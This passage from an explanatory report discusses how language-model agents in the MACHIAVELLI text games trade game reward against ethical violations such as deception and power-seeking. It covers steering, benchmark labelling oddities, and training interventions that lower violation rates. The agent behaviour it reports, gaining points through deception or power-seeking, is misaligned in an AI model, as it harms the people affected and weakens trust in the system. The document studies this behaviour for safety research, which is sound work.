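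A single exchange rate between points and violations would therefore mislead designers. The rate can also change within one game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) steered a newer language model in the MACHIAVELLI game *Hero of Kendrickstone*. Reducing the model's violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% lost no reward, but reducing it to 6.2% lost about a quarter of the reward.

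The labels also reflect the judgements of the people who made them and the definitions they worked from. White lies, for example, count as deception. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automated judge on several benchmarks, gives an odder example. Of two options, the benchmark marks finding a quiet spot for a nap as power-seeking, rather than pretending to be a rich guest on the list, so an agent steered perfectly by such labels would avoid naps. The nap may have received this label because the benchmark's measure of power includes well-being, which a nap improves.

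### Changing the model instead

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small language models to give low ratings to survey statements about a particular value, then had them play the same games. Models trained to give low ratings to statements about achievement had lower game scores and fewer violations, which is the familiar trade-off.

Training the models to care less about power had no consistent effect. Qwen3 8B scored higher and committed fewer violations, while Llama 3.1 8B scored lower and committed more. The survey statements mostly described legitimate authority and wealth, so they may have had little to do with the power-seeking in the games. Still, Qwen's result shows that a model can improve on both measures at once if it starts below the frontier.

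In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model then did better on MACHIAVELLI than one trained for just as long on the usual data. When they instead rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations, the model showed no significant gain on a representative set of ten alignment and health tests, so the reward seems to matter more than the choice of conversations.

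The model trained on these traits also did at least as well in science, mathematics and programming. But those tests don't reward misconduct, so they can't show how many points the model would give up in a game that does.
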